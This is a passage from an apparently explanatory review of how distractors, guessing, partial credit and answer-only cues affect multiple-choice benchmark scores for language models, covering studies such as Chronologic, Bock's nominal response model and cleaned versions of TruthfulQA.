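
Llama's accuracy falls by more than 20 points, but its score corrected for guessing falls by only about 9. More than half of the drop is therefore expected, because the right answer is harder to guess. GPT-5.2's corrected score falls by 3 points, which could be mostly noise because the model answered only 400 of the questions.

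The 9 points that remain for Llama come from questions where it has some relevant information but not enough. With one distractor, it scores 77.3%. If it either had the answer or picked at random, that score would imply 64% with four distractors. If it instead had an independent 77.3% chance of favoring the key over each distractor, it would get only 36% of questions right with four. Its actual score is 56.8%, closer to the first figure. Llama seems to have the answer to many of the questions, but on some it favors the key over one distractor and not another, so each added distractor makes it more likely that the options include one it picks over the key.

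How much extra distractors lower a score also depends on the questions. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2's corrected score fell from 80% with one distractor to 71% with three. On MedQA, the same change lowered its score by between 1 and 2 points.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" and told the models to choose it if they could rule out everything else. With three distractors on MedQA, GPT-5.2 chose it 74% of the time, although it had picked the original correct answer on 92% of the questions. On the journal cases, the figures were 51% and 79%. So a model may prefer the correct answer to a distractor without being sure that the distractor is wrong, and an ordinary multiple-choice score can't show whether it is sure. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the last option rather than from medical knowledge, since GPT-5.2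 chose that option for only about 25% of the journal cases when it said "I don't know" instead.

### Cities as distractors

Song and Park also tested what happens when the distractors have nothing to do with the question. They took 1,000 questions from each of four well-known tests, replaced all the distractors with names of cities, and ran the same three small models. In a separate experiment, they kept the distractors and replaced the key with "No Answer". The accuracies are in per cent:

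| Test | Original | Cities as distractors | "No Answer" as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4 | 99.7 | 40.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 98.5 | 36.5 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 98.6 | 17.1 |

When the wrong options were cities, models that had missed four in ten MMLU questions got nearly every question right, and MMLU looked as easy as the other three tests. Choosing an answer about contracts over "Lisbon" for a question about contracts takes hardly any knowledge of law.

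Song and Park were more interested in the few questions that the models still got wrong, because a question may be flawed if a model ranks a random city above the official answer. They had people read 30 of these failures and found that the method was at fault in 21. Fifteen of those were questions with "not" or "except" in them, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", where a city is a correct answer. In the other six, the cities were plausible answers, mostly because the question was about a place.

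The other nine had possible faults. Three seemed to have the wrong answer marked as correct, and three were stories that could reasonably continue in more than one way. In one of the nine, a file conversion had turned fractions into dates.

This makes the method an easy way to find a few bad questions, but it misses most of them. Experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU questions for errors and found nine flawed ones. The test with cities as wrong options flagged two questions, both among those nine. It makes sense that the method misses most errors, because a wrong key is usually still on topic. If a chemistry question has the wrong chemical as its key, a model will choose that chemical over "Lisbon". The correct chemical would have exposed the error, but the researchers removed it along with the other distractors.

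### Distractors in training

Distractors also matter when models learn from multiple-choice questions. In one common method of training reasoning models, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and a program rewards the attempts that end with the right answer. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so it also rewards lucky guesses. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the probability that faulty reasoning ends at the key as

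(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the key for some other reason, such as obviously silly distractors. Adding options reduces only the guessing term, and better distractors reduce the term containing s. With invented values of λ = 0.5, s = 0.4 and two options, faulty reasoning earns a reward 45% of the time. Using ten options lowers this to 25%. Keeping two options but using a better distractor that reduces s to 0.1 lowers it to 30%.

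They trained two models on different versions of MMLU-Pro. To find out how strong a distractor was, they had a model answer each question repeatedly and calculated what share of its wrong answers went to each option. (Like Raymond and colleagues' threshold, this doesn't penalize easy questions.) They then tested both models on questions with ten options. In the two-option rows that mention strength, each model had rated the distractors itself:

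| Training questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Two options, then eight more written by the model | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| The original ten options | 58.6 | 50.1 |

The results are better evidence for avoiding weak distractors than for seeking out strong ones, which the paper emphasizes. Training with the strongest distractor raised scores by less than a point over a random one, while training with the weakest lowered them by 3 points for Llama and almost 7 for Qwen. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter answers. A model learns nothing from a question it always gets right, because every attempt earns the same reward.

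The bottom two rows have another advantage, because their training questions had as many options as the test. Models did best when the two numbers matched, and worse the further apart they were. In ordinary evaluations too, a model that practised on four-option questions may lose some points on a ten-option test because the format is unfamiliar.

Guo, Ge and colleagues then improved the distractors in MedQA's training questions. Over seven rounds, a language model wrote new wrong answers, and a program kept those that attracted more of the trained model's errors than the weakest existing option. The paper reports average gains of about 3.2 points on five medical tests over the models before any of this training, but part of that gain came from training on the original distractors. The new ones added 2.5 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen.

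Searching for wrong answers that a model is likely to choose will sometimes turn up right ones. In a check of 5,000 questions, 652 of the new distractors meant the same as the correct answer. For one question whose answer was thiamine, the model had generated vitamin B1 as a distractor. The researchers had a filter to catch these, but it looked only for answers equivalent to the correct one, so it could miss distractors that were partly right.

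## Partially correct distractors and credit for near misses

If the key is "thiamine" and a distractor is "vitamin B1", a model that picks the distractor loses the mark even though the two names mean the same thing. Other distractors are partly true, or true but a worse answer than the key. If a tester marks all of these wrong, the score doesn't show how they differ.

### False, less apt or also right

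Suppose a test asks "Why does bread dough rise?" and offers these options:

| Option | Status |
|---|---|
| Yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps | Key |
| The flour soaks up air from the room | False |
| The dough stands in a warm place | True but less apt |
| Fermentation fills the dough with bubbles of carbon dioxide | Also right |

A model that picks the flour has either learned something false or guessed. Picking the warm place is harder to interpret. Warmth does help dough rise, so a model that picks it has learned something about baking, and its only error may be about what counts as an explanation. Fermentation is a correct answer, so marking it wrong is an error in the test.

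Extra right answers also limit how high a score can go. If 6% of the questions have a second right answer, a model that knows everything but picks between the two at random will score 97% on average. This hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but it could explain most of the errors of a model that scores 96%.

Some test writers deliberately include partially correct distractors. *Same Test, Better Scores*, on short online intelligence tests, describes puzzles in which the test-taker continues a series that follows several rules. If there are three rules, one distractor may obey two of them and another only one. The wrong answers can then be ranked by how many rules they obey, without relying on opinion, but most questions about the world have no such rules to count.

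The usual remedy is to ask for the best answer instead of the true one. This justifies a single key if the question gives a standard for comparing the options and experts agree on the best one without seeing the key. Asking "Which best explains…" rules out the warm place, because dough without yeast stays flat even in a warm kitchen. It doesn't help with fermentation, which is the same explanation in other words, so the test-taker can only guess which wording the question's author preferred. "What should the doctor do first?" can have a single key even if every option is a sensible step, as long as doctors agree on the order. If they split evenly, the tester should accept both answers or give partial credit.

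### Questions about the past

Such a standard is much harder to set when several answers are true and the question is which one a particular person would have given. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to set one in *Chronologic* for English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Their test has 866 questions based on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, novels and schoolbooks, and the correct answer usually comes from the text itself. Of these questions, 359 are cloze items with a missing phrase or sentence, 273 ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue, and 234 test knowledge and inference, including whether a model can tell that nobody at the time could have known the answer.

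Each question includes a description of its source, which determines the best answer. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would likely view the importance of Thomas Macaulay, a British official, to Western education in India. The correct answer credits Indians themselves. A distractor from a British colonial report of 1882 credits Macaulay, and would be the better answer if the description named a colonial official. Another question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna according to a 1924 radio textbook. "Compact size" is a real advantage, but the antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information".

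To check whether models use these descriptions, Underwood and colleagues kept the questions the same but gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions. Its score fell by 6 points on cloze items, 7 on knowledge and inference, and 14 on the writing tasks.

Some distractors are wrong only in style. For example, a problem in an 1895 engineering textbook is to find the force on a handle that will move part of a lathe. The key is "13.36 lbs", and one distractor is "13.4 lbf", which is the same force rounded and written with a more modern symbol. A tester can fairly mark it wrong in a test of period style, but not in a test of mechanics.

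### Which distractors win

Underwood and colleagues score the test in two ways. For models whose probabilities they can read, they use cloze scoring with the per-token average, which they call likelihood scoring and apply to every type of question. They also use free response, with a second model as judge. For 520 of the questions, the judge compares the tested model's answer only with the genuine one. For the other 346, which leave more room for disagreement, it also compares the answer with every distractor.

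This lets them count how often each type of distractor wins on those 346 questions. A distractor wins on likelihood if the model gives it a higher probability than the genuine answer, and wins in free response if the judge prefers it to the model's own answer.

| Type of distractor | By likelihood | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Partially valid | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Other text by language models | 0.55 | 0.35 |
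| Written by hand | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| From another real source | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| From the same book | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Spoken by the same character | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Negation of the genuine answer | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The distractors that human editors had identified in advance as partially valid won most often under both methods. Underwood and colleagues take this as evidence that people can predict which distractors will be difficult. They admit that the free-response figure isn't fully independent, because the judge works from a list of reasons to reject an answer, and the flaws in these distractors may count as minor under that list.

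Language models wrote most of the partially valid distractors, so the fairest comparison is with other text by language models. Their lead over that text is 34 points in free response but only 9 by likelihood. Much of the 0.64 likelihood figure may therefore come from modern prose to which other models assign high probability, whether or not it is partly right.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of nonverbal social reasoning, also found that distractors written by a model can be harder than those written by people. Each of 896 questions had one distractor by an expert and two by a Qwen model. The expert's distractor attracted 22.1% of the errors, less than the third expected if all three were equally tempting. For other Qwen models the figure was 21.0%, so they showed no sign of avoiding distractors from their own family.

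When options are scored by likelihood, negations rarely beat the genuine answer, probably because they reuse most of its wording. The two answers are then about equally probable in style, so the model can separate them by meaning. In free response, the negation is compared with the model's own prose, and it may win because it sounds more authentic. A model that loses to a negation has therefore not necessarily reversed the facts.

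### Why modern models score below chance

With three to seven distractors and one genuine answer, random guessing would get between 12.5% and 25% of the questions right. These are the likelihood results for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Cloze items | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B, trained on text from before 1930 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Talkie web 13B, trained on web text | 18.2 | 34.1 |
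| Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on period books | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 38.0 |

A model that knew nothing would do better on the cloze items than the two ordinary Qwen models. Underwood and colleagues explain that the answers to these items are long enough for style to decide the result, and that modern models assign higher probability to modern wording. The difference in style can be subtle. In their example, an 1888 medical textbook has the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke," while a modern model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word in the model's sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

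Suppose the genuine answer and a distractor both have 40 tokens. If the old-fashioned style lowers the genuine answer's log-likelihood by 0.3 per token, the total drop is 12. The distractor contradicts the passage, but this makes only a few of its words less probable and lowers its log-likelihood by 6, so the distractor scores higher. If both answers had only three tokens, the style would lower the genuine answer's log-likelihood by 0.9 and the contradiction might still lower the distractor's by 6, so the genuine answer would score higher. This is probably why the modern models do much better on knowledge questions, which tend to have short answers.

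The fine-tuned Qwen model's results support this explanation. Extra training on 119 books from 1875 to 1924 raised its cloze score from 8.6% to 36.2%, while its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly. That is probably too little text to have taught the model much about logic, but it could easily have made old-fashioned wording more probable.

In free response, the model writes its own answer instead of assigning probabilities to someone else's wording. For most cloze items, the judge compares the model's answer with the genuine one on factual accuracy and relevance, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0% on cloze items and GPT-5.6 scored 91.0%, while Talkie 1930 scored 1.5% and its instruction-tuned version scored 6.3%. In tests with known answers, the judge wrongly rejected about 4% of good responses, so 93% is close to the highest score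 a perfect model would be likely to get.

The change of method explains only part of the gap between 10.8% and 93%. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 72B scored only 19.1% on the cloze items in free response. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model, and it has no likelihood score because researchers can't read the probabilities it assigns to a passage.

The 93% also doesn't measure style, which Underwood and colleagues test separately. One of their classifiers estimates when a passage was written, and GPT-6 Astra's answers were on average only 4 years off target. Another classifier distinguishes genuine period prose from imitations by language models. On a scale where genuine prose scores about 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7, so its answers are usually sensible but still sound like a language model.

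A model could also do well because it memorized the books in training. To check this, Underwood and colleagues removed 60 obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to fill the gaps. The models got none of the 240 answers right. GPT-6 Astra was not one of the four, but the result makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the high scores in general.

### Scoring an answer by its wins and losses

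It makes little sense to pass or fail a paragraph that might or might not have come from an army engineer in 1861. For the 346 questions of this kind, Underwood and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the rating system for chess players. Every answer i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats answer j depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

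Two equally strong answers each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95% of the time.

One question asks how a US Army engineer would have answered in 1861 if someone asked what use the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns were, and whether rifled guns would replace them. There are six reference answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each pair twice, once in each order. The strengths that best explain its decisions are:

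| Answer | Editors' value | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine passage on what rifled guns are for | 1 | 4.33 |
| A genuine passage on their future | 1 | 1.40 |
| Paragraph by Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| Paragraph by Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | −1.61 |
| Passage from 1873 in British terms | 0 | −2.33 |
| Passage from 1864 on siege warfare | 0 | −3.12 |

Most of the distractors are reasonable statements about guns, but they don't fit this engineer. Gemini's paragraph overstates the case that rifled guns will win in the end, and the 1873 passage treats large rifled guns as established, though they were still unproven in 1861. The editors found little wrong with Claude's paragraph except that it was suspiciously complete. According to the formula, the weaker genuine passage would beat it only 51% of the time.

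GPT-4o's answer to this question beat the two weakest distractors in both orders but lost to both of the paragraphs written by language models. It ended by saying that the two types of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues suspect that the judge penalized this, like Gemini's paragraph, for assuming too much about the future.

The answer's strength came out at −1.65. The genuine passages have an average strength of 2.865, so it is about 4.5 below them. Underwood and colleagues turn this gap Δ into a score between 0 and 1 with another curve of the same shape:

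score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + vΔ)))

The parameter u is set to ln 9, or about 2.2, so that an answer exactly as strong as the average genuine one scores 0.9. GPT-4o's answer scored 0.159, which implies v is about 0.86. On the same curve, an answer as strong as the weaker genuine passage would score about 0.72, and one as strong as Claude's paragraph would score 0.71.

### How much the partial credit means

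The order of the answers is more reliable than the distances between them. If the genuine passages beat every distractor every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes such perfect results slightly more probable. Underwood and colleagues handle this by assuming from the start that very large strengths are unlikely. The size of the gap then depends mostly on that assumption, and they warn that this is common.

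They also chose the figure of 0.9. To fit the curve, they took questions with more than one genuine answer, held one answer back and scored it as if a model had written it. They also included some distractors that they had labelled partly acceptable. The fitted curve alone would have given an average genuine answer a score between 0.33 and 0.65, and they raised this to make the scores comparable with those on other questions. If they had chosen 0.5 and kept the same slope, GPT-4o's answer would have scored about 0.02 instead of 0.16. The ranking of answers to the same question would not have changed.

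The best score on the writing tasks is 71.7, by GPT-5.6, while the best models score above 90 on cloze and knowledge questions. Part of that difference exists because genuine writing scores only 90 on the scale used for the writing tasks.

Underwood and colleagues checked the rankings with six human readers. For each of 90 questions, two readers independently chose the better of two answers by different models. The readers agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs and with the Bradley-Terry ranking on 68.9%. The researchers deliberately chose many of the pairs to be close, so agreement would probably be higher for answers picked at random. This shows that the judge orders answers about as well as a person does, but not that 0.16 is the right score for GPT-4o's paragraph, because nobody rated an answer on its own.

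They estimate from this check that a 10-point lead on the writing tasks gives a model a 55% chance that a reader will prefer its answer to a given question. The lead has to reach about 11 points before they can be confident that readers prefer the higher-scoring model at all. GPT-5.6 is only 5 points ahead of Kimi K3, so this check can't show which of the two readers prefer. Readers would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to GPT-4.1's only about 64% of the time, even though GPT-5.6 leads by almost 28 points.

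Using Claude as the judge is another weakness. Underwood and colleagues say they would need to validate a different judge before testing Anthropic's own models. The same concern applies to the reference answers, since a Claude model rated Claude's paragraph on guns almost level with a genuine passage. The human editors also thought that paragraph was partly valid, so the judge's rating wasn't the only evidence in its favour.

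Readers who disagree about a third of the pairs couldn't have agreed on a single best answer for each question. A graded scale is better here than an answer key that many experts would reject, even though the distances between its grades are uncertain.

### What wrong choices add to a score

The Chronologic method needs thousands of comparisons by a judge. Another approach works out from the test-takers' own choices which wrong answers are nearly right. R. Darrell Bock introduced it in 1972 as the nominal response model. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each option k has a slope aₖ and an intercept cₖ. The probability of choosing option k is

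P(k | θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / (exp(a₁θ + c₁) + … + exp(aₙθ + cₙ))

The intercept reflects how attractive the option is to a test-taker of average ability (θ = 0). The slope determines how the option's appeal changes as ability rises. *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* warns that these parameters are hard to interpret directly, so it is easier to look at the probabilities they produce.

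Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied the model to language models. They illustrate it with a question from ARC-Challenge whose key is "the Sun". One of the distractors, "Saturn", tends to attract models with partial knowledge. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are just three options, with invented slopes of 1 for the Sun, 0 for Saturn and −1 for the remaining option, and intercepts of 0, 0.5 and −0.5:

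| Ability | The Sun | Saturn | Remaining option | Saturn's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| 0 | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 88% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 18.1% | 0.9% | 95% |

The share of models that choose Saturn rises slightly and then falls as ability increases. Among the models that get the question wrong, those that pick Saturn tend to be stronger, but ordinary marking gives every wrong answer a zero.

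The slopes could also help distinguish the kinds of distractor in the bread question. A false option should have a low slope, and a less apt one should have a slope somewhat below the key's. If a distractor is as correct as the key, the two should have about the same slope, because even the strongest models would still split their choices between them. A distractor with a slope above the key's would suggest that the test has the wrong answer marked as correct.

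*ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, found a similar pattern without fitting such a model. On its Arabic questions, distractors that nearly matched the right answer attracted the most errors. Gemma 3 27B's error rate was 16.2 points higher for these distractors than for unrelated ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, chose all types of distractor about equally often, as it would by guessing. When several models got the same question wrong, they tended to choose the same distractor.

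Fei and colleagues collected answers from 189 models to 31,554 questions from 14 tests. The models had to answer immediately, and the researchers recorded the probability of each option letter as the first token. They also extended Bock's formula, because two models may favour the same option for reasons unrelated to ability. The extended formula gives each model one parameter for how sharply its probabilities favour its top choice, and others for how much it favours each position in the list. A further term accounts for a model's habitual pattern of letters when a question is too hard for it.

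They measured the benefit by Fisher information, which indicates how precisely a test-taker's ability can be estimated from an answer. Doubling it is about as useful as doubling the number of questions. The total is the sum of the information from whether the answer was right and the information from which wrong option the model chose. On average, the second part added 101% to the first.

The gain varies around that average with the model's ability. In the Saturn example, knowing which wrong option a model chose adds 111% at an ability of −1, 40% at 0 and 5% at 2. A strong model makes few mistakes, and when it does make one, it usually chooses the same wrong option. For frontier models, this method would help much only on questions that they still often get wrong.

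In another experiment, Fei and colleagues fitted the options' parameters on some of the models and estimated the ability of the others from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. Right-or-wrong marks alone did better, at 0.979. The wrong answers also show which questions a model failed, which may improve the estimate, since a model that fails only hard questions is probably a good one.

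### Is the extra information real?

Research on human exams gives a reason to be careful with the 101% figure. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, compared Bock's model with one that uses only whether each answer is right. His simulations indicated that the extra information Bock's model seemed to extract was an artefact, and he concluded that the model has the wrong structure for multiple-choice questions.

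As ability falls, the formula gives nearly all the probability to the option with the lowest slope, although a person who knows nothing would be more likely to guess among the options. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* explains that a later version, the multiple-choice model, adds a hidden "don't know" state for such people. García-Pérez found that even this version beat ordinary marking only when a distractor's popularity rose and then fell as ability increased, as Saturn's does, and he wrote that this rarely happens in real data. But Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) report in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* that such curves are frequent.

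Fei and colleagues calculated their information figure from the fitted curves, so it is only as reliable as those curves. Their tests on held-out data are more convincing. Their model correctly predicted the most probable option 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method fitted only to right and wrong marks. The fallback term may also help with test-takers who know nothing.

They then compared the estimated abilities of 48 language models with their places on Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of replies. The rank correlation was 0.920 for their method and 0.866 for plain accuracy. For Bock's original model, it was 0.766 when they fitted the model to the probabilities and 0.831 when they fitted it to the final choices. Knowing which wrong options a language model chose was therefore not enough to improve on plain accuracy, and could make the ranking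 worse. The gain came after they separated ability from habits such as preferring a certain letter.

### Ranking a model without diagnosing its mistake

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared the answers of 27 models on 15 tests, with and without options. The version for the 2026 ICML conference adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made, so wrong choices are an unreliable guide to what a model misunderstands.

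The arithmetic question about Natalia's clips shows how this can happen. The right total is 4 + 2 = 6, and the distractors are 2, 4 and 8. Suppose a model misreads "half as many" as "half as many again" and calculates 4 + 6 = 10. Its answer isn't on the list, so it might choose 8 as the closest option. A tester who sees the 8 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had overlooked the word "half" and added 4 and 4.

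This doesn't contradict Fei and colleagues. A tester can rank models by their errors if stronger and weaker models tend to choose different distractors, whatever the reason. In the Saturn example, a model with an ability of 1 makes 88% of its errors by choosing Saturn, compared with 50% for a model with an ability of −1. A model that chooses Saturn once is therefore only 1.8 times as likely to be the stronger model as the weaker one. After 20 errors on similar questions, the odds would typically be about 700 to 1. The tester would then be nearly certain which model was stronger, but might still not know why it preferred certain distractors.

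The two teams also studied different behaviour. Fei and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities of the first token, while many of the models Raman and colleagues tested reasoned at length while seeing the options. A model that reasons can work backwards from the options or rule some out, so its final choice may have little to do with the answer it initially favoured.

A model doesn't always choose the same wrong option when it answers a question again. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), the model Jev answered a set of questions eight times. It got 1,079 of them wrong at least once and chose 1,676 different wrong options on those questions. If each failure had come from a fixed misconception tied to one distractor, it would have chosen only 1,079.

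Right answers can be just as misleading when a model rejects the distractors for wrong reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked open models to explain their verdict on each option in a Spanish medical exam. A model acting as judge rated 11% to 21% of the reasons for rejecting a distractor as wrong, and many correct answers depended on at least one such reason. One of these reasons contradicted the fact that pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbed fingers. The judge sometimes misinterpreted reasons about negatively worded options, so the real share of wrong reasons is probably somewhat lower.

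Diagnosis from wrong answers can work if the distractors suit the purpose and the tester looks for patterns across many questions. Segado and colleagues used about 10,000 students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test whose distractors reflect common mistakes about motion. They gave each student several abilities or tendencies instead of one, so that a student's inclination to choose an option became

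t = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + b

Each θ is one of the student's tendencies, each a is how strongly that tendency affects the option, and b is the option's general appeal. The first tendency closely followed the total score. Thirteen others each affected a smaller set of distractors. Segado and colleagues showed that the distractors for two of these tendencies matched misconceptions physics teachers already knew about. They call the results preliminary, since a shared tendency might also come from something like difficulty reading graphs.

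Fei and colleagues' method assigns each model only one ability, so it can't separate misconceptions in this way. Adding more abilities would be difficult with 189 models, many of them closely related, instead of 10,000 students. Another obstacle is that most tests of language models don't use wrong answers that represent particular misunderstandings.

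## Answering without seeing the question

A model may be able to pick the right option without seeing the question. A tester can check this by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. The share of items the model then gets right is called its choices-only accuracy. This should be no better than guessing if the options contain no clues to the answer, but on many popular tests it is much higher.

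### What the options can give away

Suppose a test-taker sees these options and nothing else:

```
A. It was cheaper.
B. It was heavier.
C. It lasted longer in dry climates, provided that people oiled it every year.
D. It was easier to paint.
```

People can sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from its length, without seeing the question. The right answer tends to be longer and more specific than the wrong ones, because test writers often have to add conditions to make it strictly correct. Sometimes the wrong answers are longer instead. In HaluEval, which tests whether models can tell accurate answers from made-up ones, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

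Other cues depend on how the options relate to each other. If three options belong in a kitchen and the fourth is a car engine, the engine is the odd one out and may well be the key. In other questions, the key may be the option that shares the most wording with the rest. A writer who starts with "a large red triangle" may make distractors by changing one detail at a time, which gives "a small red triangle", "a large blue triangle" and "a large red circle". A test-taker has to know the test writers' habits to tell which cue to trust, and a model can learn those habits from examples.

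An option can also stand out because people write about it more. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, Paris is a reasonable guess for many questions about cities.

Story Cloze questions give a short story and two possible endings. In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often choose the right ending from the style of the endings alone. A year later, Gururangan and colleagues tested models on inference questions, which ask whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to Namjoo and colleagues, models that saw only the hypothesis scored about 67% on a well-known set of these questions, about twice the chance level.

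### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the key without the stem. They used a test's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. These are some of the results, in per cent, with the correction for chance added:

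| Test | Options | Guessing | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |

The uncorrected scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, but the corrected scores are 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. By this measure, models can answer nearly twice as much of MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, even though it was meant to improve on MMLU.

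The extra options are probably part of the reason, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote them. If a classifier could recognize all six added options by their style, and did as well on the remaining four as it does on MMLU, it would score 39% on the ten-option test, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured. The two scores may be close by coincidence, because MMLU-Pro's questions also differ from MMLU's.

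A difference in style between human and machine can't be the only explanation. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the question, the key and all the distractors. Perhaps a model phrases an answer it takes from a document differently from one it makes up. In Ovcharov (2026), *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 law questions. Its own choices-only accuracy was 38.1% with these and 27.4% with the originals, but with so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

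GoldenSwag shows how hard it is to remove such cues. It is a subset of HellaSwag, selected to avoid known flaws. Models that were simply asked to guess the ending did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. The selection made the cues harder to notice without training, but a model could still learn them.

Training makes a large difference. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The trained score therefore measures how well a model can separate the correct answers from the distractors after studying that test, which an ordinary model may never have done. The score also doesn't show what distinguishes them, because a model that knows some facts can learn to pick whichever option is true without relying on cues in the wording.

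### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA has had this problem twice. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) presented 817 questions to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They intended models to answer in their own words, so they collected many right and wrong reference answers, including several wordings of the same answer. They also made a multiple-choice version with one right answer and four or five wrong ones for each question.

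At first, testers used cloze scoring, so the model never saw the options together. Later testers listed all the options in the prompt, and repeated wording became a clue to the answer. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. Two of the wrong options say that you will fall in, and others say that you will drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The correct answer, that nothing happens, is the odd one out.

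Another question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Two of its four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, and only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja turned these tricks into a procedure. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that it could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right with the question hidden, though he later noted that this figure might be slightly too high. When they had a Gemini model carry out the steps, it scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

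TruthfulQA's makers responded quickly with a version that gives each question one right and one wrong option, so a model can't find the answer by looking for the odd one out (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). They chose each wrong option by hand to express the misconception behind the question, and kept the two options similar in format and length where they could.

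They also argued that earlier scores were probably valid. Scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and nearly all models did better with two options, which suggested that the extra options hadn't helped. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80% on the new version. To match that on the old one, it would have to solve half of the questions it didn't know by tricks such as finding the odd one out. A model that solved 40% of them that way would still do better on the new version, so the comparison rules out only very heavy use of the tricks.

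The new version has its own cues to the true answer. The true answer opens with a negation such as "No" in a quarter of the pairs, while the false answer does so in only 6%, according to *judging by the cover*, the website for Namjoo and colleagues' paper. Namjoo and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on six features of each answer, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the number of words. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

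Some of this is hard to avoid, because the questions are about misconceptions and the true answer is often "no". World knowledge must also explain some of Qwen3-4B's 83%, since many of the answers are full sentences that are true or false on their own.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs that reinforced the cues until their classifier scored only 52.2%, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. To test the effect of this cleaning, they trained classifiers to recognize true answers from the internal representations of nine language models, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation and the hedging. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% when trained on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% when trained on the cleaned set. It had apparently learned to rely on style as well as truth, and cleaning reduced its reliance on style. On naturally worded pairs, cleaning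 made no significant difference for any of the nine models. The cleaned set is balanced only for those six features, so other cues may remain.

### How common the right answer is

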